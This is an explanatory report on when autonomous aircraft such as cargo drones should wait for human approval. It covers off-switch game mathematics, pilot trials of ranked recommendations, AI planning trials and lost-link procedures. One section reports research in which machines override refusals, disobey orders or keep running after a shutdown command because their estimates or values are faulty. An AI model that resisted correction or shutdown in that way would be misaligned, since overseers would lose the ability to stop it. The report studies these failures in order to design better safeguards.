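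When two people can authorise an attack, the aircraft also needs a rule for whose orders to follow. If the F-22 pilot orders an attack and a ground commander cancels it, obeying whichever message arrives last would mean that a radio delay could determine whether the aircraft attacks. One sensible rule would allow only one designated person to authorise an attack at any given time, but allow either the pilot or the commander to stop it.

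## When is it worth waiting for a human decision?

An aircraft that waits for approval burns fuel, and the person who answers may choose badly. Waiting is worthwhile only if the answer is likely enough to prevent a mistake. Decision theory can put a value on waiting, and the usual starting point is a simple game about switching off a robot.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to benefit a human but is unsure what the human wants. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human, U, may be positive or negative. It can act at once, do nothing, or propose the action and let the human approve or refuse it. Doing nothing is worth 0. For the cargo drone, the action might be diverting to airport C, and doing nothing would mean staying on the last approved route. U is then how much better or worse diverting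 is than staying on that route.

Suppose the human knows U and always chooses well. They approve the action if U is positive and refuse it if U is negative, so waiting gives the larger of U and 0, written max(U, 0). The robot doesn't know U and has to compare averages, but whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold for the averages:

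E[max(U, 0)] ≥ E[U] and E[max(U, 0)] ≥ 0

Waiting is therefore never worse than acting or doing nothing. It is better than both if U could be positive or negative, even if the robot is 99 percent sure that the action is good. The advantage over acting at once is the average loss that the human's refusals prevent, so it shrinks as the robot becomes more confident.

The proof depends on the human's answer reflecting U. If the human approves or refuses at random, waiting yields U some of the time and 0 the rest, which on average cannot beat the better of the two. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

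### Delay and human error

The game also has no penalty for waiting. This example adds one, using invented figures. Diverting to C has an 80 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 20 percent chance of being worth −30, because fog may close the runway there. The remote pilot can call the airport and ask, but the drone burns fuel while it waits.

| What the drone does | Calculation | Expected value |
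|---|---|---|
| Diverts at once | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 | 2 |
| Waits for a perfect authoriser, at a delay cost of 3 | 0.8 × 10 − 3 | 5 |
| Waits for one who is right 80 percent of the time, at a delay cost of 3 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 30 − 3 | 2.2 |
| Waits for the same person, at a delay cost of 4 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 30 − 4 | 1.2 |

In the last row, diverting at once scores higher than asking. To see why, let b be the chance that the action is bad, L the loss if it is, G the gain if it is good, q the chance that the authoriser is right, and c the cost of delay. The advantage of waiting over acting is

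b × q × L − (1 − b) × (1 − q) × G − c

The first term is the harm that the authoriser prevents, here 4.8, and the second is the benefit lost when they refuse a good action, here 1.6. Waiting is therefore better than acting if the loss from the delay is less than 3.2. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), which deals with software agents built on language models, gives a general version of this rule: a machine should hand over a decision when its own expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus the loss caused by asking.

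A fixed accuracy of 80 percent is a crude description of a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model someone who errs mostly when little is at stake, and who approves an action with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where a larger β means more erratic choices. With β at 10, this person would refuse the good diversion 27 percent of the time but approve the bad one less than 5 percent of the time. They would be right in only 78 percent of cases overall, yet their decision would be worth 5.6 before the cost of delay, compared with 5.2 for the authoriser in the table. An operator therefore needs to know which mistakes its remote pilots make, as well as how many. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics, whatever its beliefs and whatever the pattern of human error.

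Even a perfectly rational remote pilot may make the wrong decision if the drone has information that they lack. For example, the drone's sensors might detect ice on the wings that the pilot's screen does not show, so the pilot reasonably refuses a diversion. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that private information of this kind can make it better for a machine not to defer, even when it has the same goals as the human. Sending the pilot more data may not solve the problem, because the paper also finds that more communication can make the machine defer less.

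Letting the pilot send information back may help. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) constructs a case in which the machine has one piece of evidence and the expert has another. Either one deciding alone is right only half the time, while a system that combines both pieces does better. Similarly, a remote pilot could reply that fog is forming at C, and the drone could rank its options again with that fact included. If the pilot only refused, the drone would have to infer the reason.

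### How long to wait

Waiting usually does more harm the longer it lasts. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes software assistants that managed meetings for a research group in California. When the assistants waited indefinitely for an answer, other people wasted time in the meeting room. The team then had the assistants decide for themselves if they received no reply within five minutes. This worked better until one assistant reached the time limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.

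The fixed limit did not account for how much harm a wrong decision would do. Scerri and colleagues replaced it with a calculation that takes the quality of each possible decision-maker's choice, subtracts the harm from waiting, and weights the result by the chance of a reply at each moment. It follows that if each extra minute does the same harm and brings the same chance of a reply, a machine that was right to ask should keep waiting, however long it has already waited. This is rarely true for aircraft, because the harm from waiting jumps when an airport is about to go out of reach.

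Waiting wastes less time if the aircraft has something useful to do in the meantime. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search for an answer or ask a person who is only sometimes available. In one example, the search succeeds half the time and the person is available half the time. An agent with nothing else to do searches first and asks only if the search fails, so the person answers in 50 percent of cases. An agent with other work to do asks at once, and the person answers in 75 percent. A drone could apply this by asking about the diversion while the routes to B and C are still the same, because waiting for the answer then uses no extra fuel.

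### When the aircraft is too sure of itself

All of these calculations use the aircraft's own estimates. Suppose the real chance of fog at C is still 20 percent, but the drone's software puts it at 2 percent. The software values diverting immediately at 9.2 and waiting for a perfect authoriser at 6.8, after subtracting a delay cost of 3, so the drone diverts without asking. With the correct probability, diverting is worth only 2 and waiting 5.

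If authorisation is only a term in the score, a system that is confident in its estimates will assign it little value, even if that confidence is unjustified. The same error that makes approval necessary can therefore make waiting for it look like a waste of fuel. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which a machine learns a person's preferences from their choices. In that model, deferring is never the best choice if the machine has no uncertainty left and the person can make mistakes.

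Even a very small chance that the human's answer is misleading can make waiting for it worth less than acting at once. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers a software assistant that may book a hotel for someone. The booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90, with every value equally likely, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5 if the answer is always reliable. If the answer has more than about a 1.2 percent chance of being misleading, booking without asking scores higher.

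Neth also distinguishes deferring to someone from learning from them, since a machine that only learns from a refusal can still go ahead. In the drone example, a refusal from a pilot who is right 80 percent of the time lowers the chance that the diversion is good from 80 to 50 percent. The diversion is then worth −10 on average, so the drone would stay on its route even if it treated the refusal only as advice. But a drone that was initially 98 percent sure the diversion was good would still be 92 percent sure after the refusal, and would divert anyway. The remote pilot therefore has no authority to stop a drone that treats refusals only as evidence.

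Designers could make the software less certain of its estimates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens the incentive to wait, but that adding more uncertainty than the evidence supports makes the machine less useful, especially if it has many options. They also assumed that the human was the only source of information about U. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that this incentive weakens if the machine can get the same information elsewhere. A drone that receives fog reports directly from C has less to gain from asking the pilot, so better data links could reduce the role of human approval in a purely score-based system.

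### Obedience and correction

Following every order also has a drawback. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always obeys with one that works out from past orders what the human wants and acts on that. If the second robot has an accurate model of the human, it does at least as well on average, and better when the human makes mistakes, but it must sometimes disobey to gain this advantage.

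The result reverses if the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models lacked such features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. A drone whose software does not count people on the ground, for example, has an incomplete score and may treat a pilot's refusal to fly over a school as a mistake. Irrelevant extra features made the simulated robots more obedient and did no lasting harm. The researchers suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks how well its model explains them. If the fit is poor, the robot should keep obeying. They expect that robots will eventually decide intelligently when to follow orders, but advise designers to err on the side of obedience until then.

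*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which there is a 10 percent chance that a programmer's sign error has turned one of the machine's costs into a benefit. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the theory behind the off-switch game.) In half of the cases with the error, the machine ignores its orders and causes a loss of 50. This lowers the average result by 2.5, and the human can gain at most 2, so the human loses on average whatever they order. A shutdown command doesn't prevent this loss, because the faulty machine calculates that it should keep going.

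Carey then hard-codes the machine to obey the shutdown command and changes nothing else. The human can now give orders worth 0.9 on average. He chose the numbers to show that such a failure is possible, so they don't measure how common it is. But they support his argument that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify, rather than on the whole system of values and probabilities being correct.

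Before the off-switch game appeared, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) doubted in *Corrigibility* that uncertainty about values would be enough to make a system corrigible, meaning that it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. A system that is unsure what to value may still be committed to a faulty way of working it out. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes the related criticism that the off-switch result applies only to a machine that already aims at what the human wants, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

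Soares and colleagues also showed that if approval leads to a higher score than refusal, the system can raise its score by avoiding refusal. They tried to balance the two so the system would score the same either way, but such a system has no reason to keep its shutdown function working in any new software it creates. They left the problem open, and *The shutdown problem* (2024) later proved three theorems suggesting that it affects a wide range of agents.

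These worries are mostly about machines far more capable than a route planner. Soares and colleagues themselves say it is easy to make a simple system shut down on command. For a cargo drone, Carey's example is mainly another reason to keep the authority check separate from the planner.

### Inside or outside the score

There is a good case for using the score to decide when to ask for a human decision. The score can account for the stakes, the delay and the reliability of the person answering, and using it avoids wasting a remote pilot's time on trivial questions. A fixed rule can also forbid a good action when time is short. If the storm is so close that waiting reduces the expected value by 20, asking even a perfect authoriser has an expected value of −12, while diverting at once is worth 2.

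A condition outside the score is useful because it still works when the estimates are wrong. Its value depends mainly on how much harm the action could do. The table compares the diversion with a more dangerous action that could cause a loss of 300, such as ending the flight in a field that may have people in it. Both cases assume a possible gain of 10, a perfect authoriser and a delay cost of 3.

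| | Diversion | Graver action |
|---|---|---|
| Possible loss | 30 | 300 |
| Software's estimate of the chance of that loss | 2% | 0.2% |
| Cost of requiring approval if the estimate is right | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Benefit of requiring approval if the real chance is 20% | 3 | 57 |
| How likely the software must be to make this error before the rule pays | 44% | 4% |

Requiring approval for the diversion is worthwhile only if the software is wrong nearly half the time. For the graver action, a 4 percent chance of such an error is enough to justify requiring approval. These figures are invented, but in general, the case for requiring approval regardless of an action's score is stronger when the possible loss is larger and harder to reverse.

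Scerri and colleagues added rules of this kind after people had used their assistants for a while. Users could forbid an action outright, for example by barring an assistant from deciding by itself just before a meeting. The software then looked for the best plan that broke none of the rules. If the rules forbade every action in some situation, the software also ruled out earlier steps that might lead there. This would keep an autonomous aircraft from flying to a point where every safe option needs an approval that may not come.

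Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes that a machine still score its options but give safety strict priority over the task. Nayebi proves that this makes the machine accept correction in a version of the off-switch game, without relying on its uncertainty about what people want. Because no benefit to the task can outweigh safety, the designers must choose carefully which actions need permission.

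The two approaches can work together if the score can only add requests for approval. Before the flight, the operator decides which actions always need approval and which to authorise in advance, using measured delays and error rates where they are available. During the flight, the drone may use the score to decide to request approval for an action it already has permission to take, but never to skip an approval the operator requires.

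A remote pilot who supervises several aircraft can answer only one at a time, so too many optional questions would keep other aircraft waiting. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats human oversight as a limited resource and studies when to use it. The drone's delay cost should therefore include the time its question takes from the other aircraft, as well as its own fuel.

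## Do people decide better when they are shown a ranked list?

In the calculations above, the authoriser decides alone. In most designs, though, they see the aircraft's ranking first, and it affects what they check and choose. Trials with pilots since the 1990s suggest that a good ranking can save a lot of time in hard cases, and that a bad one leads some pilots to make choices they would probably have avoided on their own.

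### The NASA planner in a simulator

In 2010 Meuleau and colleagues put NASA's Emergency Landing Planner into a full-motion simulator of a twin-engined airliner. Five crews of professional airline pilots each took part for two days. Every run began in cruise. After one to three minutes the simulator introduced a simulated damage event, and the crew had to pick a runway and fly to it.

The 36 scenarios combined three regions of the American West, two flight plans in each, mild or severe weather, and damage to the left wing, the horizontal tail or the vertical tail. Crews had one of three aids in each run. The simplest listed nearby airports, grouped by runway length. The second ranked them by risk but ignored the weather on the way and gave no route. The third, the full planner, listed options from lowest to highest risk, five to a screen, with a route to each and symbols for its main risks.

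In mild weather the full planner gave no measurable gain. A large airport with a long runway was usually the right choice, and crews found it easily with the simpler aids. In bad weather crews had to look through many airports before finding one with acceptable conditions. In a few of the hardest cases they took more than 20 minutes to decide with the plain list and four to five minutes with the planner.

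The team had also expected the planner to help more when the damage was severe, but it didn't. They suspected that the adaptive controller steadied the aircraft so well that crews had time to investigate their options by hand. The planner's routes gave no clear advantage in speed or quality, because the pilots could work out good enough routes themselves. The pilots still preferred the full planner throughout, even in mild weather, and said it reduced their workload. This is a good reason to think crews would use such a tool, but weak evidence that it would improve their decisions.

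Meuleau and colleagues acknowledged that the trial had too few runs for firm statistics. Each crew flew 16 runs, for a total of 80, but the 36 scenarios and three aids made 108 combinations. The crews also got to know the airports and became better at handling each kind of damage over the runs, so the team varied the order of the scenarios between crews to offset this. By the second afternoon, some pilots were tired enough to crash in the easier scenarios. The saving of 15 minutes or more therefore suggests what a list can do in a bad case, but it is not an estimate of the average saving.

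### Good advice that crews ignored

The planner ranked a 13,000-foot runway at Colorado Springs low because visibility there was one mile in blowing snow, with a strong crosswind. Several crews chose it anyway, and almost all of them crashed. The top-ranked runway was only 7,000 feet long but had good visibility and a strong headwind, and the crews that chose it generally landed safely.

Here the ranking was better than the pilots' instincts, but showing it on the screen was not enough to overcome them. This may be partly because the small cockpit screen marked each option's main risks with symbols but had no colour to show how severe each risk was. Pilots train for years to want a long runway, so they need to see that the snow is the bigger danger.

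Crews also flew long distances with badly damaged aircraft, apparently without considering that the damage might get worse. The planner could not predict such changes either. It assumed the control envelope stayed constant after the damage, so it had to run again if something else failed.

Another run shows how a recommendation can go out of date. Damage to the aircraft's left wing made right turns difficult. When the damage occurred, the planner's route to the runway at Clayton, New Mexico, began with a right turn. The aircraft flew on while the crew looked at other options. By the time they chose Clayton, a right turn was no longer practical, and the planner's latest route went left. The crew turned left more tightly than the planner recommended and joined the final approach further out.

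Clayton was still the top choice, and one of the few places where crews had any success landing in those conditions. Only the route was out of date, which is why an approval should cover the route as well as the destination.

### A dial for shortening the list

In *Development and Evaluation of an Automated Path Planning Aid*, Watts, Christmann and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested whether letting pilots shorten the list themselves helps. Their mock cockpit listed possible landing sites with an overall score for each, and pilots could open a page of separate scores for factors such as weather and runway length. One version added a dial that limited the list to certain types of landing site, depending on how serious the emergency was.

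Eight airline pilots each handled eight emergencies, four with the dial and four without. They acted as a first officer who picks the site while the captain flies. They chose one of the two best sites in 27 of 32 runs with the dial and 21 of 32 without it. They took an average of 115 seconds with the dial and 104 without. Neither difference was statistically significant. All eight pilots said the dial made the system better, and half said much better. These results are too weak to support the paper's conclusion that the dial was effective.

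A bigger problem is that the researchers judged the pilots' choices against the same ranking they showed on the pilots' screens. The ranking came from one expert, a commercial pilot with more than 20,000 flying hours, who had no time limit. A pilot could therefore get a perfect result by always taking the top option. The study measured agreement with the list and could not test whether the dial helps anyone notice a bad first choice, because the top-ranked site was the best by definition.

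In the scenario with a fire on board, seven of the eight pilots rejected the expert's first choice. They may have chosen badly under pressure, but the expert, who had unlimited time, could easily have undervalued speed. One participant remarked that in a fire only the nearest runway matters. A panel of experts might have shown which explanation was right.

The clearest result was that pilots took longer in unfamiliar emergencies. They took 95 seconds on average in emergencies they had trained for, such as an engine failure, and 125 seconds in ones they had not, such as a stuck rudder. They also looked at more sites in the unfamiliar cases, about six instead of four. Looking at more sites took longer but did not lead to clearly better choices.

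### When the suggestion is wrong

Unlike these two trials, *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) deliberately included a bad recommendation to see who would accept it. Thirty airline pilots worked through four cases in which weather blocked the planned route. Ten pilots sketched their own routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival times. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had the same tools as the second group, but the computer showed them a suggested route at the start of each case.

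In the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the software treated the weather forecast as certain. Its suggested route passed between two severe thunderstorms that could have grown and merged. Four of the ten pilots who saw this suggestion at the start accepted it. Three of the ten who could ask for a route chose it, as did one of the ten who only sketched.

Pritchett (2001), in *Techniques For Improving Pilot Recovery From System Failures*, cites this as evidence that faulty information led roughly 40 percent of pilots into poor plans. That slightly overstates the effect, because one pilot in ten chose the same route with no suggestion. The groups were also small, so even if the software had no effect, chance would produce a gap of four pilots to one or wider, in that direction, about 15 percent of the time.

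The first case gives firmer evidence that a suggestion changes what people do. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 flew the one it proposed, which passed fairly close to a storm. Of the ten who had to sketch their own, two chose that route and six kept further from the storm. Both routes were reasonable. The pilots who sketched had to pick each point along the way, so they zoomed in, saw how close the next leg came to the storm, and wondered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the others glanced at the whole route on a national map and thought it looked fine.

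Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. In the San Antonio case, nine of the ten pilots who began with the computer's suggestion still worked out at least one quite different route, compared with five of the ten in the sketching group. Several of the pilots who began with the suggestion drew the better western route, noticed moderate turbulence near the end, and rejected it for that one fault. They then went back to the computer's route without checking it as strictly. One said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

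The suggestions also prevented mistakes. In the second case, four of the ten sketchers flew south around a storm, into headwinds that three of them had not looked up. That route used about 3 percent more fuel and took eight minutes longer. With the computer's help, 19 of 20 pilots went north.

Pritchett's own project included a harsher test. Twelve US Army helicopter pilots flew a simulator with an additional warning display. In the last of 14 failures, the first engine was losing power, but the display showed a fault in the second engine and an instruction to shut it down. The torque gauges contradicted this. Four pilots shut down the good engine and crashed. Two began to follow the instruction but noticed the conflict in time. Another reduced power on the good engine, could not make sense of the readings, and landed. The other five disregarded the display from the start.

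All 12 had dealt correctly with a similar failure earlier in the session, so the false instruction most likely caused the errors. Experience made no obvious difference, as pilots with many and few flying hours were evenly spread between those who followed the display and those who did not.

One possible remedy is to make people work out their own plan first, as Layton's sketchers did, but Pritchett's second study suggests that this can have drawbacks. Twelve airline pilots planned emergency approaches with paper charts, with a program that predicted the flight path of any plan they typed in, or with the same program and a plan already loaded. Their workload was highest when they typed in their own plans, and those plans took about a minute and a half longer to fly than the preloaded ones. A clumsy keypad was probably part of the reason, but an emergency is still a bad time to give someone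 extra work just to keep them alert.

These results affect the value of waiting for approval. In the earlier example, a diversion had a 20 percent chance of causing a loss of 30, and asking first cost 3. Suppose the authoriser approves every good diversion and refuses 90 percent of the bad ones, roughly the rate at which the sketchers avoided the bad route. Asking is then worth 2.4 more than diverting at once. If the authoriser sees the recommendation first and therefore refuses only 60 percent of the bad diversions, the advantage falls to 0.6. These figures are only illustrative, because the 1994 results concern routes around storms rather than cargo drones, but most of the benefit of human approval can disappear even when the authority rules stay the same.

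### Several aircraft and one remote pilot

None of these experiments compared management by consent with management by exception, and the pilots in each had only one aircraft. The experiments' timings are still relevant to the choice between the two.

The Georgia Tech pilots took an average of 110 seconds to choose a site, even with a ranked list and someone else flying. Suppose a storm forces four cargo drones to request diversions from the same remote pilot at once, and each decision takes that long. The fourth drone would get its answer after 7 minutes 20 seconds, and under management by consent it would need somewhere safe to circle until then. If the drones were instead managed by exception with a 30-second window, all four would turn before the pilot had decided on the first request.

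Objecting to an obviously bad plan may be quicker than choosing a good one. Before setting the time allowed for objections, an operator should still measure how long its remote pilots need when supervising as many aircraft as they will in service. If the time allowed has to be shorter than that, it would be more honest to authorise the action in advance.

Management by exception, which treats silence as agreement, may also make automation bias worse. Layton's pilots relied on the computer's route even when they had to select it, and accepting a route by staying silent takes even less effort. This is an inference, but researchers could test it by planting the same bad recommendation where people must approve it and where it proceeds unless they object, then comparing how many people stop it.

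Remote pilots sometimes know more than the aircraft. In *Avoiding automation surprise*, Grindley, Phillips and colleagues interviewed nine pilots of medium and large drones, five of them from the Royal Air Force. Each pilot described one occasion when they stepped in on their own initiative and another when the system prompted them. In three of the nine unprompted cases, the pilot was dealing with a fault that the system had not yet reported, and in three others the pilot was avoiding bad weather. The researchers asked only for incidents that had not ended badly, so the interviews cannot show how often pilots fail to step in when they should.

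In these interviews, the pilots mentioned what the display showed more often than anything else. When the system raised the alarm, they also talked more about working out what had gone wrong before choosing a response. They would have needed more than an alarm and a recommended airport.

### DASH and the flood of options

Computers can now produce far more courses of action than a person can read. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which AI tools helped military staff plan operations. The tools do not fly aircraft, but the trials are relevant here because a person still has to choose from the options the tools produce.

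In the first trial, according to Breaking Defense, staff with AI tools made decisions seven times faster and dealt with twice as many problems. In the second, an algorithm generated a course of action in 10 seconds, while a person took 16 minutes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports that some of the algorithm's plans would not have worked because they left out factors such as the effect of weather on infrared-guided weapons.

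The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software in that trial was about as accurate as the humans. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. One algorithm's recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time, before a change that would have raised this above 90 percent. If 70 percent of 300 options are valid, 90 are not, and checking all 300 at ten seconds each would take a person 50 minutes. Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the project, told Breaking Defense that humans would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. Checking could therefore take up much of the time saved in planning, unless the software filters its own output well.

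Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that in the third trial, in September 2025, 97 percent of the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options met the same standard.

The comparison favoured the software in several ways. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately gave the participants unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing material, which the humans tended to forget under pressure. The company with the best tool had reformatted all of it for its software beforehand. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the trial, said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. The simulation did not fully include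 weather, so staff added its effects by hand.

This is still good evidence that software can produce sound plans quickly from well-prepared data. It is much weaker evidence about authorisation, because the headline figures measure the quality of the plans, not how well people chose among them. One participant said her trust grew as she used the tools, although she described some of their output as "about 80% solutions". Growing trust is welcome if the tool is reliable, but someone who works with a tool that is right 97 percent of the time gets little practice at spotting its errors, and the error rate may rise when nobody has prepared the data.

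The Air Force continued this work in 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions in a related experiment called MASH, and *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) covers a further DASH trial. To test human approval, the most useful addition to these experiments would be a few plausible but bad plans at the top of the list.

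### Helping the authoriser notice a bad first choice

Layton and colleagues recommended that the computer show the best option of each kind, such as the best route north of a storm and the best one south of it. The person then has to look at the weather to choose between them. This seems the most promising change to a ranked list because it targets their pilots' mistake of judging the alternative more strictly than the suggestion. They did not test this design, and warned that people might fixate on the options shown and miss a better one. For the cargo drone, the computer would show the best way to reach B next to the best diversion, instead of five slightly different routes to C.

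Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich designed a display of this kind at the German Aerospace Center for a fighter pilot who manages several drones (*Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, 2026). It shows the current plan and the alternatives side by side. Each has a bar for overall success, one for how well it meets the objectives and one for risk. Icons underneath turn yellow or red when something is wrong.

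The separate bars for objectives and risk are more useful than the overall bar. In the paper's example, a plan that meets 60 percent of the objectives at 80 percent risk has an overall success rate of 40 percent. This matches the average of 60 and 20, where 20 is 100 minus the risk. If that is the formula, a plan that meets every objective at 80 percent risk scores 60, while one that meets half of them at 40 percent risk scores 55. Many commanders would disagree with that ranking, but they can do so only if they see both the objectives and the risk.

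Ernst and colleagues have not yet tested the display with fighter pilots. Earlier displays in the same style helped airline and drone pilots notice abnormal system states. A bad plan is harder to notice, because an icon turns red only if the software has detected the problem. On the flight to San Antonio, the software treated the forecast as certain, so the icons for its dangerous route could all have stayed grey.

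Reasons have the same weakness if they come from the same faulty model. The false helicopter display gave a diagnosis as well as an instruction, and the diagnosis made the instruction more believable. A reason is most useful when it directs the authoriser to evidence they can check elsewhere, such as a torque gauge or a radar image. It should also be short. The helicopter pilots rated more detailed diagnoses as more helpful only up to the third of six levels. At the sixth level, which added instructions, more of them said the display slowed them down.

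Showing uncertainty would address what went wrong in Layton's third case most directly, although none of these trials tested it. In the earlier example, diverting to C scored 60 and continuing to B scored 50, assuming an 80 percent chance of a clean flight. If the forecast supports anything from 70 to 90 percent, the score for B could be anywhere from 25 to 75. A screen for the remote pilot might then look like this, with an invented score for A:

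| Option | Score | Main reason | Where to check it | Decide by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divert to C | 60 | Clear of the storm | Weather report from C | 14:30 |
| Continue to B | 25 to 75 | Storm may cross the route | Latest radar image | 14:30 |
| Return to A | 40 | Safe, but no delivery | Weather report from A | 14:50 |

With single scores of 60 and 50, C looks clearly better. With the range, the remote pilot can see that the choice depends on the storm and that they should check the radar image. But the range is only as good as the software's estimate of its uncertainty, and Layton's program would have shown no range.

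The deadlines deal with the problem from the left-wing run, but the list also has to stay current during the flight. Pritchett warns that a plan that keeps changing can worsen pilots' understanding of the situation, and that asking them to consider each new version would distract them from other tasks. A reasonable compromise is to update the figures continuously but keep the order fixed while someone is reading, and to warn them clearly if the top option changes.

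The option to re-sort or filter has the least support. It might help a remote pilot whose priorities differ from the software's. In Pritchett's study, for instance, airline pilots exceeded flap speed limits more often when a fire or a medical emergency made time critical than when the aircraft had a fault. But sorting only rearranges information the software already has. If the list leaves out the chance that two storms will merge, the dangerous route can come first however the pilot sorts it.

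A simpler option would be to show the weather map and the aircraft's position for a few seconds before the ranking appears. The people who sketched routes in Layton's study noticed the storm because the task made them look closely at the map, and a short delay might bring some of that benefit without making anyone draw a route. Researchers could test this with the same planted errors and measure whether it prevents enough mistakes to justify the delay.

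## What should the aircraft do when nobody can answer in time?

A better display doesn't help if the remote pilot is out of contact, unconscious or busy with another aircraft, or if the emergency is over before anyone could read a message. The aircraft still has to do something, so people need to decide beforehand what that will be.

### Why no answer comes

Suppose the cargo drone is on its way to B, with the storm ahead, and has asked for approval to divert to C.

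If the radio link fails at that moment, the remote pilot may know what the drone should do but cannot send it the command. If they know what the drone will do next, they can still telephone air traffic control and explain it. The drone may still receive weather and airspace information over other connections. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that losing contact with the operator should not be critical for a highly autonomous aircraft. Such an aircraft would still need a lasting link to those information services, or sensors good enough to replace them.

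If the remote pilot has collapsed or is overloaded, the request goes unanswered even though the link works. A colleague could answer it, so the ground station should pass the request on before the drone takes any automatic action. A single pilot on board an aircraft usually has no such colleague.

The link and the pilot may also both be fine, but the event too fast. Say a rescue helicopter takes off from the motorway and climbs towards the drone. It is 1,500 metres away, and the two are closing at 100 metres per second, so they will collide in 15 seconds. If the drone needs 5 seconds to get clear and the radio takes 3 seconds each way, the time left for a human decision is

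15 − 5 − 6 = 4 seconds

At 1,100 metres there would be no time at all.

A drone gets no reply if its link is lost or its pilot is absent. It can tell which has happened if the ground station automatically acknowledges every message. This matters because a colleague can answer for the pilot only if the link still works.

### Four answers prepared in advance

| What the drone does | Example | Who has in effect authorised it | How it can go wrong |
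|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed procedure | After two minutes without a link, flies a published route to C | The operator who wrote the procedure | The storm may have moved onto the route |
| Uses authority granted before flight for a named emergency | If the link is lost and B is unsafe, chooses between A and C | The operator or remote pilot who granted it | A faulty sensor may report an emergency that isn't happening |
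| Announces a plan and allows a short time to object | Turns for C after 30 seconds unless the remote pilot objects | Whoever set up the rule, and the remote pilot if they saw the notice | Silence may mean that nobody saw it |
| Takes a default safe action | Circles in clear air | The designer and the operator who accepted the default | The action may stop being safe |

A period for objection is useless when the link is down, and too slow for the helicopter. A fixed procedure suits the helicopter because the drone can start turning without searching for a plan. Authority granted in advance is more useful during a long loss of link because it lets the drone act on its own ranking as conditions change. But the operator has to describe the emergency carefully. A permission to land in a field after engine failure is dangerous if one broken sensor can trigger it, so it makes sense to require two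 independent signs of the failure before any drastic action.

A default action like circling is safe only until the fuel gets low or the storm arrives, and the drone then needs another instruction. A complete default is therefore a sequence, such as circling for ten minutes, then flying to C, then coming down on empty ground if C is out of reach.

Most drones today rely on fixed procedures that often do not weigh the aircraft's survival against its mission. A 2026 survey by Nagarajan and colleagues found that some do not consider survival at all. A system failure, or even poorer performance on the mission, may trigger an emergency landing or end the flight. That protects people on the ground if the drone is about to lose control, but it can also destroy a drone that could have flown home. Changes of plan usually come from the remote operator, so the harder decisions depend on a working communication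 link and on the operator having time.

### A known route or a better one

The Ministry of Defence noted in 2011 that an uncrewed aircraft in civil airspace would need a predictable response to a lost link. A controller who knows the response can move other traffic out of the way. In one design in the German survey, the aircraft tries to regain contact by climbing or by returning to the last point on its route where the link worked.

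The drone could instead plan a new route with its own computers. This may save the aircraft if the storm has drifted across the published route to C, but controllers cannot know in advance which way the drone will turn.

Controllers need to protect much less airspace if they know the drone's route. At 60 metres per second, the drone covers 18 kilometres in five minutes. If it could have gone in any direction, controllers would have to protect a circle of about 1,000 square kilometres. If they know its route to within two kilometres on either side, they need to protect only a strip of about 72 square kilometres. Near a busy airport, the smaller area could allow other flights to continue.

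Predictability also depends on who knows about the failure. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that a procedure the drone's operator can predict may still surprise other pilots, who may not know that the drone has lost its link. A sudden climb to regain contact could take it into their path.

A reasonable compromise is to publish two or three lost-link routes before the flight and let the drone choose among them. It would take the first route unless the weather or another hard constraint blocked it, and would broadcast its choice on a separate transmitter. Controllers would watch a few strips of airspace until they received the broadcast, and only one afterwards. The drone would need authority to leave the published routes only if none of them was safe. This rules out some good routes, but that is probably worth accepting in shared airspace.

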